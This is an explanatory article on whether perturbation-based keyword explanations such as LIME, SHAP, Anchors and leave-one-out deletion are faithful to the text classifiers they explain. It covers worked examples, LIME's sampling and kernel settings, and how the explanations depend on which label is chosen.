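# Faithfulness and label-dependence of perturbation-based explanations for text classifiers

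## Text classifiers, keyword explanations and what it means for one to be faithful

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, or labels. Businesses use classifiers to sort customer reviews into positive and negative, and researchers have built others that predict from a hospital's notes whether a patient will return. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and a person can learn very little from the arithmetic inside them about why a given text got its label. Researchers have therefore developed methods to explain individual predictions. A common kind of explanation is the keyword explanation, a short list of words from the text, usually with weights, offered as the reason for the prediction.

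The best-known method for producing keyword lists is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME finds keywords by deleting words from the text and recording how the classifier's output changes. According to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), it remains popular even though repeated runs can give different results. A keyword list is faithful if its words are the ones the classifier used.

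### What a classifier returns

Take a film review and a classifier with two labels, positive and negative. Chen and Ji (2019), in *Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation*, set out the steps for the networks they studied. The network first turns the text *x* into a vector *f(x)*, a list of numbers known as the text representation. Each label *y* has a weight vector *u_y* of the same length, which the network learned in training. The label's score is the product of the two:

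*h(x, y) = u_y · f(x)*

The last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to 1. If the review scores 2 for positive and −1 for negative, the classifier returns 0.95 and 0.05.

Models trained on labelled examples for one task are still the standard tool for text classification. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found them as accurate as prompted large language models or more so, at a tenth to a hundredth of the running cost. A newer kind of service, the typed decision model, needs no task-specific training and answers a question about a text with a probability for each option. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the predictors from 24 published papers with one such model,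 Jev. It beat the original or came within half a point of it on 12 of 46 test sets, and task-specific training remained the most accurate option. Explanation methods can treat the two kinds of system much alike, since both return a probability for each label. But Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so a method that deletes a word and looks for a change may miss a change smaller than 0.01.

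A single review can involve three different labels. The true label is the one people gave the text, for instance when annotating the data. The predicted label is the one the classifier gives the highest probability. On one standard set of film-review sentences, Chen and Ji's convolutional network predicted the true label for 85% of the sentences, so the two labels differ for the other 15%. The explained label is the one the user chooses for the explanation method, which then works on that label's probability.

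It is easy to overlook which label a LIME explanation is for. Ribeiro and colleagues explain each label separately. In one example, an image classifier gave a photograph probabilities of 0.32 for electric guitar, 0.24 for acoustic guitar and 0.21 for Labrador, and they used LIME to produce an explanation for each of the three labels. According to the documentation of lime, the software package that implements the method, its text function explains label number 1 unless the user asks for something else. If a sentiment classifier numbers negative as 0 and positive as 1, the default explanation of a scathing review is for the label "positive".

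This does little harm when there are only two labels. A deletion that lowers the probability of positive raises the probability of negative by the same amount, so the weights for the two labels have the same size and opposite signs. That symmetry doesn't hold with twenty labels, and a keyword list for label number 1 may have little to do with the prediction the user wanted to understand.

### Two lists for one review

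An example from Chen and Ji illustrates the main difficulty. A reviewer calls a film "a truly moving experience, and a perfect example of how art", done right, "can help heal, clarify, and comfort". Two neural classifiers both correctly label the review positive, but LIME's keywords are "a, moving, can" for one and "perfect, comfort, truly" for the other.

Most people would rather rely on the classifier with "perfect" on its list. Chen and Ji agree, saying that its explanation is easier to interpret and so people will trust its prediction more. They also scored both lists with SentiWordNet, a dictionary that gives words positive, negative and neutral values. The list with "perfect" got 0.625 for positive sentiment and the other list got 0. The dictionary is a crude measure here, because "truly" alone has a value of 0.625, so "perfect" and "comfort" added nothing. Neither did "moving", which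 most readers would take as praise. Still, "a" and "can" are clearly not reasons to call a film good.

The odd list doesn't show whether the classifier or LIME is at fault. The classifier may have relied on "a" and "can" because of some accident in its training data, in which case LIME's explanation is accurate and the classifier is poor. Or the classifier may have relied on "perfect" and "moving", as a person would, and LIME's explanation is wrong. Similarly, "perfect, comfort, truly" might accurately describe a sensible classifier or make a bad one look sensible. Chen and Ji's inference from a better-looking list to a more trustworthy prediction therefore also requires both lists to be accurate.

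Outside evidence sometimes supports an odd keyword list. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of the held-out posts correctly. LIME's keywords for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the word was an excellent predictor within that collection. On a new test set of 819 web pages for each label, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second classifier, trained without many of the features that do not generalise, did worse on the original posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%).

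Editing that first list to look more sensible would have hidden the fault. The evidence for the list is indirect, though. The word counts and the fall in accuracy show that the classifier as a whole depended on quirks of the collection, but they don't show that these particular words determined how it classified this post.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Later work relies on this distinction. Because "reasoning" overstates what a film-review classifier does, we can call an explanation faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used to reach its output. By these definitions, "a, moving, can" is implausible but may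 well be faithful, while "perfect, comfort, truly" is plausible but may not be faithful.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds the criterion of utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone do a task such as checking a claim. An explanation can do well on any one of these criteria and badly on the others.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. A list of three words simplifies a large network, so it must lose information, and for some texts the loss will matter. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that a yes-or-no standard leads only to counterexamples, eventually for every method. They would rather know how far to rely on a method for a given task or group of similar texts. Ribeiro and colleagues had already set a similarly weaker standard. They reasoned that nothing short of the whole model describes it completely, so they asked only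 for local faithfulness, meaning that the explanation should match how the model behaves on inputs close to the one being explained.

A simple formula could reproduce a model's behaviour around one review without resembling the computation that produced that behaviour. It would then fit Ribeiro and colleagues' formulation of faithfulness better than Jacovi and Goldberg's.

The distinction matters legally in some settings. US lenders that reject an applicant must state their principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that if lenders could give unfaithful reasons, they could cite something innocuous when the real basis was a protected characteristic. *SCM-based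 Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) raises the same worry about classifiers that label court judgments, where a plausible explanation can make a biased or arbitrary prediction look principled.

### Why inspection cannot settle it

People cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, they would have to know already what the model used, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. Volunteers who rate a keyword list can report only how reasonable it seems, which is its plausibility. Comparing the list with words that human annotators marked as important does not measure faithfulness either, because annotators mark the words that ought to matter. An explanation method also has to account for wrong predictions, where the model may have used words that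 no annotator would choose.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing, so they would accept more of the correct predictions and reject more of the mistakes, even though the highlights had no connection with what the model used. This system is contrived, since it would have to know in advance which predictions were correct, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' results.

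Some classifiers are designed to make their explanations faithful by having a selector pick out words and a predictor receive only those words. Researchers had accepted the highlighted words as faithful because they are provably the predictor's whole input. In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found a loophole. The selector could highlight words near the beginning for one label and near the end for another, and the predictor could then recover the label from the words' positions and ignore their meaning.

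To see whether the patterns carried such information, they trained a separate network to guess the original model's decision from the positions of the highlighted words, without the words themselves. On two-label film reviews, the network was right between 52% and 63% of the time for three systems, compared with 50% by chance. On news articles with four labels, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They did not take these modest margins as proof that the predictors used the patterns, but concluded that nothing in the design prevents it. They called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and added the condition that an explanation must also work the way its readers will assume it does.

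### Three disputes

Inspection cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, so researchers need other evidence. They disagree about whether an explanation should apply to a single label, whether deletion or similarity is the better source of evidence, and what counts as a test of faithfulness.

A LIME list explains one label's probability. Chen and Ji remark that such explanations are "tied with model predictions", and they suspect that this is why LIME gave them steadier results than a method that ignores the label. The tie has an obvious use, since someone who sees the prediction "positive" wants to know why it was positive. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, consider it a danger, because a method that takes a label as its input can favour the words that support that label and omit those that count against it. Suppose a reviewer calls a film perfect in one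 line and tedious in the next, and the classifier gives positive a probability of 0.55. A list that contains "perfect" but not "tedious" makes the classifier look much more certain than it was. Jethani and colleagues prefer explanations that preserve the probabilities of all the labels together. They would object even to an accurate explanation of one label's probability, because they doubt that it is the right thing to explain.

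Deletion-based explanations remove a word and measure the change in the classifier's actual output. The argument over deletion and similarity starts from the fact that this tests the classifier on damaged text. Removing "like" from "I like this movie" leaves "I this movie", and if a classifier was trained only on whole sentences, its response to the fragment may be poor evidence of how it handles the original. Similarity-based explanations leave the text intact. Chen and Ji tried running each word through the network by itself and picking the words whose vectors lie closest to *f(x)*. Other versions offer similar training examples as evidence for a prediction. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) put several similarity measures through three minimal tests, and some did poorly.

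The scoring formula in Chen and Ji's version uses *f(x)* but leaves out *u_y*, the part that links the representation to a label, so the method picks the same words for every label. It also needs access to the vectors, which a service that returns only probabilities does not supply.

People can agree on which words an explanation lists and still disagree about how to test its faithfulness. Suppose a review contains both "perfect" and "wonderful", and either word alone is enough for a confident positive prediction. Deleting "perfect" hardly changes the probability, which suggests that the word did not matter, but deleting everything else leaves the probability high, which suggests that it did. Shanklin and colleagues show that widely used tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute the conflict to the explanations themselves, since a list of words does not specify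 whether the prediction depended on those words or whether the words would have been enough to produce it. In their view, faithfulness is a single requirement that leaves such choices open, and how people will use the explanation should decide them. Sun, however, considers measuring faithfulness an open problem. A model's decision process cannot be observed directly, so every test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and the results can change with the task and the model.

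## How LIME finds keywords by deleting words

LIME makes thousands of copies of a text with some words deleted, called perturbed texts, and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple formula, the surrogate, that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. The words with the largest weights in the surrogate become the keyword explanation. The user can change the settings at almost every step, and some settings affect which words appear in the explanation and even whether a word counts for or against the explained label.

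### Making the perturbed texts

LIME first lists the distinct words in the text, then represents each version of the text as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each word present and a 0 for each word missing. The review "good plot, good acting, weak ending" has five distinct words, so the original is 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Changing the entry for "good" to 0 gives "plot, acting, weak ending", because LIME removes every occurrence of a word at once. Ribeiro and colleagues chose this representation so that people could read the explanation whatever features the classifier uses.

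According to lime's documentation, users should keep the default setting, which removes all occurrences of a word together, unless the classifier uses word order, as neural classifiers usually do. The default gives every "not" in a review the same weight, even though one may reverse the meaning of its sentence and another may make no difference. The alternative setting treats each position separately and replaces a removed word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ". The package also splits words at apostrophes, so "isn't" becomes "isn" and "t", and a perturbed text can contain half of a negation.

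According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021), LIME picks a number between 1 and *d*, the number of distinct words in the text, with every number equally likely. It then deletes that many words at random. By default it uses 5,000 texts, including the original. On average, a perturbed text has lost slightly more than half its words. A review with 30 distinct words has over a billion possible versions, so 5,000 is a tiny sample, and a second run will draw a different sample.

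The classifier then returns the probability of the explained label for every perturbed text, which is usually the slow step. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes. If a commercial model charges per call, one explanation requires 5,000 paid calls, although the same calls can be used to explain every label if the model returns all the probabilities.

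### Weighting the texts and fitting the surrogate

A text that has lost one word tells more about the original than a text that has lost nearly all of them. LIME therefore gives each perturbed text *z* a proximity weight, which sets how much the text counts in fitting the surrogate:

*π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / 2ν²)*

Here *D(z)* is the cosine distance between the row of ones for the original and the row for *z*, and *ν* is the bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. For a text that keeps *k* of its *d* words, the cosine distance is *1 − √(k/d)*. As Mardaoui and Garreau point out, the weight thus depends only on how many words are missing. Deleting "the" moves a text exactly as far from the original as deleting "not". The code multiplies the distance by 100, so its default bandwidth of 25 corresponds to 0.25 in the formula and produces these weights:

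| Share of words deleted | Proximity weight |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.0003 |

LIME is only loosely local by this measure. In a long review, texts that have lost more than half their words still carry about 18% of the total weight. ELI5, another package that implements LIME, is even less local. Its default weight is the cosine similarity itself, so a text with a quarter of its words left gets a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.14. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they find LIME's default unsatisfactory in many respects.

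LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises

*Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)*

where the sum runs over the perturbed texts and *f(z)* is the classifier's probability for the explained label. For text, the surrogate is a constant plus one weight for each word that is present: *g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d*. The first part of the objective penalises surrogates that miss the classifier's outputs, especially on texts close to the original. The second part, *Ω(g)*, keeps the explanation short. It is zero if the surrogate uses at most *K* words and infinite if it uses more.

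Finding the best *K* words exactly would mean comparing an enormous number of combinations. Ribeiro and colleagues instead approximated the search with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to exactly zero, and then fitted the chosen words' weights by ordinary least squares. The lime package now uses a different method, and lists up to 10 words by default. If the user asks for six or fewer, it adds words one at a time. Otherwise, it fits a surrogate to all the words and keeps those with the largest weights. It then refits the chosen words by ridge regression, which adds a small penalty for large weights.

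LIME lists the words by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign. A positive weight means that the explained label tended to be more probable for perturbed texts that contained the word. The package also reports the local fit as *R²*, the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs on the perturbed texts that the surrogate accounts for. The ELI5 documentation advises users not to trust an explanation with a poor fit.

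*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME variants, gives two possible causes of a poor fit. The perturbed texts may not show how the classifier behaves near the original text, or the surrogate may be too simple to match that behaviour. A linear surrogate adds up the effects of single words, so it cannot represent how one word changes the effect of another.

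### "Not good" by hand

The phrase "not good" has only four versions, so we can work through all of them. Suppose a sentiment classifier assigns them the probabilities of "positive" in the second column below.

| Text | Classifier | Surrogate, texts count equally | Default proximity weight | Surrogate, default weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.0003 | 1.1 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
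| "good" | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| "not good" | 0.2 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.2 |

If all four texts count equally, the weight for each word is the average of its two effects. Adding "not" to the empty text changes the probability by −0.1, and adding it to "good" changes it by −0.7, so its weight is −0.4. Adding "good" to the empty text changes the probability by +0.4, and adding it to "not" changes it by −0.2, so its weight is +0.1. The constant is 0.65. This surrogate is off by 0.15 on all four texts, and no other weights would reduce the total squared error. ELI5 avoids this problem by default because its surrogate also has weights for pairs of neighbouring words, such as "not good".

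With the default proximity weights, the empty text has almost no influence on the fit. The surrogate can then match the other three texts nearly perfectly, with a weight of about −0.7 for "not" and −0.2 for "good". The word "good" has changed sign and now counts against "positive". The surrogate gives the empty text an impossible probability of 1.1, but this error hardly affects the fit. The near-perfect local fit is not evidence of a good explanation, because a formula with three adjustable numbers can always match the three texts that still count.

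Both weights for "good" correctly describe the classifier. When the text contains "not", adding "good" lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.2, which gives the weight of −0.2. Averaged over texts with and without "not", adding "good" raises the probability by 0.1. A keyword list shows only one of these weights, and the reader cannot tell that the bandwidth determined which one.

The calculation leaves out the ridge penalty and the random sampling, which both matter for such a short phrase. LIME always deletes at least one word, so about half of the 5,000 texts would be empty, while the original would appear only once. The 2,500 empty texts have a combined weight nearly equal to that of the original. With these counts and the ridge penalty included, the default settings give about −0.33 for "not" and +0.17 for "good", so "good" would keep its positive sign in a real run.

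Sign changes also occur in longer texts. Mardaoui and Garreau varied the bandwidth and tracked the weight of the word "came" in one document. The weight was negative at a bandwidth of around 0.1 and positive above 0.2, which is close to the default of 0.25.

### What the weights converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau's main result is that LIME's weights converge to a fixed vector as the number of perturbed texts grows, and that this vector depends only on the classifier, the text and the settings. Differences between runs with the same settings are therefore sampling noise, and drawing more perturbed texts reduces them.

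The theorem also gives a number of texts that guarantees a given accuracy, but this number is too large to be of much practical use. It grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and includes a factor of *e* to the power *10/ν²*, which is more than 10⁶⁹ at the default bandwidth. In experiments, LIME was far more accurate with 5,000 texts than the guarantee would suggest. Mardaoui and Garreau ran it 100 times with default settings on a decision tree and on a linear model, explaining documents with 35 and 29 distinct words, and the weights agreed well with the theory's predictions.

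The limiting weights are also linear in the model. If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, LIME's weights for it are the sum of its weights for the other two. This makes some complicated models easier to study, such as a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. LIME's explanation of the forest is the average of its explanations of the trees. The result is less helpful for a neural classifier. Its label scores are sums, but the softmax that turns them into probabilities isn't linear, so adding up explanations of the parts of a score does not give an explanation of the probability.

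For simple decision trees, the theory shows that LIME finds the right words. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, a model returns 1 if a review contains "food" or contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. For a review with all three words, LIME gives them clearly positive weights and the other words weights close to zero. If the review is long and all perturbed texts count equally, the theory gives weights of about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two.

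The original review contains "food", so the model would return 1 even without "about" or "everything". Those two words still get weights of 0.2 because "food" is missing from half of the perturbed texts, and in those texts the output depends on them. LIME's weights therefore describe the classifier's behaviour across all the perturbed texts, including those without the word that determined its output for the original review.

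Mardaoui and Garreau also studied linear models that use TF-IDF values. A word's TF-IDF value is high if the word is frequent in the document and rare in the collection. The model multiplies each word's value by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. LIME's weight for a word is then approximately

*1.36 × coefficient × TF-IDF value*

A word with a coefficient of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the model's output and gets a LIME weight of about 0.82, roughly 1.4 times its contribution. The weight is larger because the model rescales each document's values to a fixed overall length, so deleting some words raises the values of those that remain. This factor is about the same for every word, so LIME still ranks the words correctly. The derivation assumes an infinite bandwidth and a document in which no single word dominates, but experiments at the default bandwidth matched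 its result.

None of this shows that LIME is faithful to the classifiers people most want explained. The proofs leave out the step that selects *K* words, and they set the ridge penalty to zero, which is reasonable only when perturbed texts far outnumber words. The models they cover are also ones a person could understand without LIME. A method should at least recover the known answer for such models, but it could do so and still fail on a neural network where the effects of words depend heavily on each other.

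*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derives LIME's limiting weights for a simple classifier built on attention, a mechanism by which a network gives some words more influence than others. The result requires assumptions about the length of the text. In that analysis, LIME replaces a missing word with a placeholder, and a word's weight is close to zero whenever the word and the placeholder contribute about the same amount, even if the word influences the output.

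### Leave-one-out deletion, SHAP and Anchors

Leave-one-out deletion is the simplest of the other methods that remove words and observe the output. It removes each word from the original in turn and uses the change in probability as the word's weight, so a text of 30 distinct words needs 31 calls to the classifier instead of LIME's 5,000. For "not good", it gives −0.7 for "not" and −0.2 for "good", the same weights that LIME's surrogate had when the empty text dropped out. In the "food" example, however, it gives all three words a weight of zero. Removing "food" leaves "about" and "everything", which are enough for an output of 1, and removing either of those leaves "food", which is also enough.

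Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied leave-one-out deletion to three sentiment networks. They explained the true label instead of the predicted one to find the causes of errors. They measured the relative change in the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the true label's probability. In the most accurate network, erasing "masterpiece" raised the loss by an average of 104 times its original value. This figure is large partly because a confident correct prediction starts with a loss close to zero.

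The words whose removal helped the network were more revealing. In "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", whose true label is negative, erasing "revelatory" cut the loss by 90%. In "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", which is positive, erasing "skip" cut it by 83%. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks struggled when the context cancelled or reversed a word's usual sentiment.

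Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP takes its weights from game theory. A word's Shapley value is the change in output when the word is added, averaged over every order in which the text could be built from nothing, one word at a time. "Not good" has two orders. Adding "not" first lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.4, and adding it second lowers it from 0.9 to 0.2, so its value is −0.4. The value for "good" is +0.1. The two values add up to −0.3, the difference in output between the empty text and the full phrase.

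Lundberg and Lee call this last property local accuracy and combine it with two others, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that features absent from the input get no weight. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, its weight must not fall. They proved that among methods that explain an output as a sum of weights, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME with its usual settings violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

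SHAP is nevertheless close to LIME mathematically. LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and uses a different proximity weight for a text that keeps *k* of *M* words:

*π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]*

*C(M, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* words out of *M*. The weight is infinite for the full text and for the empty text, which forces the surrogate to match both exactly. In a ten-word text, versions with one word left and versions with one word missing each have a weight of 0.1, while a version with five words has a weight of only 0.0014. SHAP's kernel therefore makes the empty text one of the two most important versions, whereas LIME's default kernel gives it almost no weight. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats SHAP's regression as a special case of LIME's and notes that different kernels give different weights.

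Shapley values' mathematical guarantees cover how to divide the changes in output among the words. They do not make the classifier's response to an empty or nearly empty text any more relevant to the original prediction. Lundberg and Lee define a missing feature by averaging over the values it might have had, but this average is hard to compute for text, and simpler approximations again depend on inputs with parts removed or replaced. Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because the number of versions of the text doubles with each added word.

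*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses rules instead of weights. An anchor is a set of words whose presence almost guarantees the predicted label. To meet the required precision, at least 95% of perturbed texts containing those words must get the same label as the original. Among the rules that pass, the method selects the one that applies to the most perturbed texts. It starts from an empty rule and adds words one at a time, using more of its classifier calls on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart.

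Ribeiro and colleagues designed anchors partly to deal with negation. In one example, LIME gave "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad", and a reader might wrongly conclude that "not" is a good sign in other reviews. The anchor for that sentence was the pair "not" and "bad", so it applies only to sentences containing both words. Their method also replaces words with similar ones of the same part of speech instead of deleting them. *LIME-LLM* (2026) keeps LIME's linear surrogate but has a language model write fluent variations of the text.

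The same two examples show how much the choice of method matters:

| Method | "Not good" | Review with "food", "about" and "everything" |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, texts count equally | "not" −0.4, "good" +0.1 | "food" 0.7, the others 0.2 each |
| Leave-one-out | "not" −0.7, "good" −0.2 | 0 for all three |
| SHAP | "not" −0.4, "good" +0.1 | "food" 0.67, the others 0.17 each |
| Anchors | "not" guarantees negative | "food" guarantees an output of 1 |

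All the entries accurately describe the same two models. The entries differ because a word's effect depends on which other words are present, and each method differently reduces those effects to one number or one rule.

In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) found similar disagreements in experiments with simple classifiers. They also found that Anchors can omit a word the classifier requires. Their classifier labeled a review positive only if it contained both "very" and "good". For "Food is very very very very good!", the anchor included both words, but it left out "very" after they added a fifth one.

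This happens because the implementation they tested masks each occurrence of a word separately, with a probability of one half. With four copies of "very", all four are masked in 6.25% of the perturbed texts, so "good" alone has a precision of 93.75% and fails the test. With five copies, all five are masked in only 3.1% of the texts, and "good" alone passes. LIME does not have this problem because it deletes every copy of a word together.

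### When the model returns only a label

LIME needs a number for each perturbed text, but some classifiers output only a label. A language model asked to label a review, for example, may return just the word "positive". Ribeiro and colleagues' original definition allows for this by setting *f(z)* to 1 if the classifier outputs the explained label and 0 otherwise. The algorithm runs as before, but it can no longer detect a change in probability that leaves the label the same.

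Suppose the classifier in the "not good" example returns "positive" when the probability is above 0.5. Only "good" then gets a 1. With the default proximity weights and each text counted once, LIME gives "not" a weight of −1 and "good" a weight of 0. The drop from 0.4 to 0.2 when "good" is added to "not" no longer affects the result, because both texts are labelled negative. If all the texts count equally, the weights are −0.5 and +0.5. But the empty text is on the borderline, so a trivial difference in how the classifier treats it could make its label positive. The weights would then be −1 and 0, which would remove "good" from the explanation.

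In longer texts, most deletions leave the label unchanged when the classifier is very confident. If only 100 of 5,000 perturbed texts get a different label, LIME has to estimate all its weights from the contrast between those 100 and the other 4,900. If none do, every weight is zero, even though the classifier must have used something in the text.

When the model's answers vary at random, repeated runs can recover some of the lost information. Running the same perturbed text 20 times and recording how often the answer is "positive" gives an estimate of the probability of that answer. The typical error of this estimate can be as large as 0.11, which is larger than the effect of most single words in a long review. Doing this for 5,000 perturbed texts would take 100,000 calls.

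Researchers studying language models' longer outputs have found substitutes for probabilities. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) considers services that return only text. An existing version of LIME for language models cannot run on these services because it needs output probabilities. Some variants in *PromptExp* (2024) give each token (a word or piece of a word) of the original output a 1 if it reappears after a deletion and a 0 if it doesn't. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests a version of LIME whose surrogate predicts how similar the new output is to the original sentence, measured by comparing the vectors of their words.

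These substitutes work best when the output is long enough to change by degrees. When a classifier answers with a single word, as it often does, PromptExp's rule gives the same 1 or 0 as before, and a similarity score can take only as many values as there are labels. The score would also measure how similar the words "positive" and "negative" are, rather than how close the model came to choosing the other label.

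A prompted model can also name its own keywords. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT classify the sentiment of texts and explain its answers, then compared its explanations with those from LIME and from occlusion, which hides parts of the input. Such a list requires no deletion, but the model generates it as text, and nothing in that process ensures that it contains the words that determined the label.

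Anchors needs only the classifier's labels, not its probabilities, because its precision is the share of perturbed texts that keep the original label. It can show that certain words were enough to secure the prediction, but it cannot rank them by how much they contributed.

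## The case for explaining the predicted label

Someone who sees that a classifier has labelled a review negative usually wants to know why, so the surrogate should fit the probability of the predicted label. A word that affects other things the classifier computes about the review, but not that probability, is not a reason for the prediction.

The way a neural classifier computes its probabilities supports this argument. With two labels, the probabilities depend on a single number:

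*(u_positive − u_negative) · f(x)*

The text representation *f(x)* may contain hundreds of numbers, but a change to it affects the prediction only if it changes this product. Suppose part of the representation encodes a film's genre and the output layer does not use that part. Deleting "western" could then change the representation a lot without changing either probability. LIME would give "western" a weight close to zero, whereas a method based only on the representation might rank it first.

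Explaining a particular label also shows whether each piece of evidence counts for or against it. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. A doctor can compare each item with what they know about flu. "No fatigue" might count in favour of some other diagnosis, so listing it as important without naming a diagnosis would be much less useful.

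The argument applies to wrong predictions too. The photograph that an image classifier labelled "electric guitar" showed an acoustic guitar. LIME's explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which made the mistake understandable. An explanation for "acoustic guitar" would have shown what supported the correct answer, but not what led the classifier to the wrong one. Li and colleagues looked for the causes of errors by explaining the true label, but their examples had only two labels, so anything that lowered the probability of the true label raised that of the wrong one by the same amount.

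### Three meanings of "tied to the label"

When Chen and Ji describe LIME's explanations as "tied with model predictions", they could mean any of three things. The method may take a label as an input, which makes it a label-dependent method. The keywords may change when the model's outputs change. Or a reader may be able to work out the label from the keywords. A method can have one of these properties without the others:

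| Method | Takes a label as input | Keywords respond to the model's outputs | Reader can work out the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Looking up the label's words in a sentiment dictionary | Yes | No | Usually |
| Chen and Ji's similarity method | No | Only if the representation changes too | Sometimes |

A hypothetical dictionary method, given the label "positive", would return the review's most positive words according to SentiWordNet. Readers could easily work out the label from these words, but the method never runs the classifier, so its explanation would be the same for a good classifier and a random one. Faithful keywords must depend on the model, which researchers test by randomising the model's parameters.

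LIME calculates its weights from the classifier's outputs, so in principle it meets that requirement, but some changes in those outputs do not affect the keywords. For example, if the probability of "positive" rose by 0.05 for every perturbed text, only the surrogate's constant term would change.

Readers may be unable to tell which label an explanation is for, even when the explanation method takes that label as input. LIME produced "a, moving, can" for the label "positive", and few people would guess that label from those words. When there are only two labels, "positive" and "negative", LIME's word lists for them differ only in the words' signs. If a program prints the words without their signs, the two explanations are identical, and even someone who knew the classifier perfectly could not tell which label LIME had explained. A reader might still guess the prediction from a word like "perfect",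 but only by relying on what the word means.

Keywords can also reveal the label but explain little else. In *Entailment-Driven Privacy Policy Classification with LLMs*, Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2024) applied LIME to PrivBERT, which sorts paragraphs of privacy policies into 12 categories. Most of the keywords were specific to the category, such as "third" for "third party sharing/collection". But only 18.3% of the explanations overlapped by at least half with the passages that legal experts had marked as the reason for a label, compared with 16.2% for passages chosen at random from the same paragraphs.

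That comparison measures plausibility, not faithfulness, and it puts LIME at a disadvantage because LIME picks scattered words while the experts marked continuous passages. But it shows that a revealing keyword may add little, since someone who already knows that the label is "third party sharing" learns almost nothing from "third".

### Why a word's weights cancel across labels

Mardaoui and Garreau's result that LIME's weights are linear in the model's output also determines how the explanations for different labels are related. Suppose LIME explains every label with the same perturbed texts, the same proximity weights and the same words. The weight of word *j* for label *y* is then a sum over the perturbed texts:

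*w_j(y) = Σ a_j(z) · f_y(z)*

Here *f_y(z)* is the probability of label *y* for text *z*. The number *a_j(z)* depends on which words the texts contain and how much each text counts, but not on the label. Adding up the weights of word *j* for all the labels therefore gives the weight it would get in a single surrogate fitted to the sum of the probabilities.

For every text, the probabilities add up to 1. The surrogate for this total has to predict 1 whichever words are present, and it can do so perfectly with a constant of 1 and a weight of zero for every word. Each word's weights across all the labels must therefore add up to zero:

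*Σ w_j(y) = 0, summing over the labels*

The ridge penalty in the lime package does not affect this result, because it applies only to the words' weights and not to the constant.

With two labels, the explanation for one label is the explanation for the other with the signs reversed. In the "not good" example with all texts counting equally, the weights for "positive" were −0.4 for "not" and +0.1 for "good", so the weights for "negative" are +0.4 and −0.1. The constants are 0.65 and 0.35, which add up to 1.

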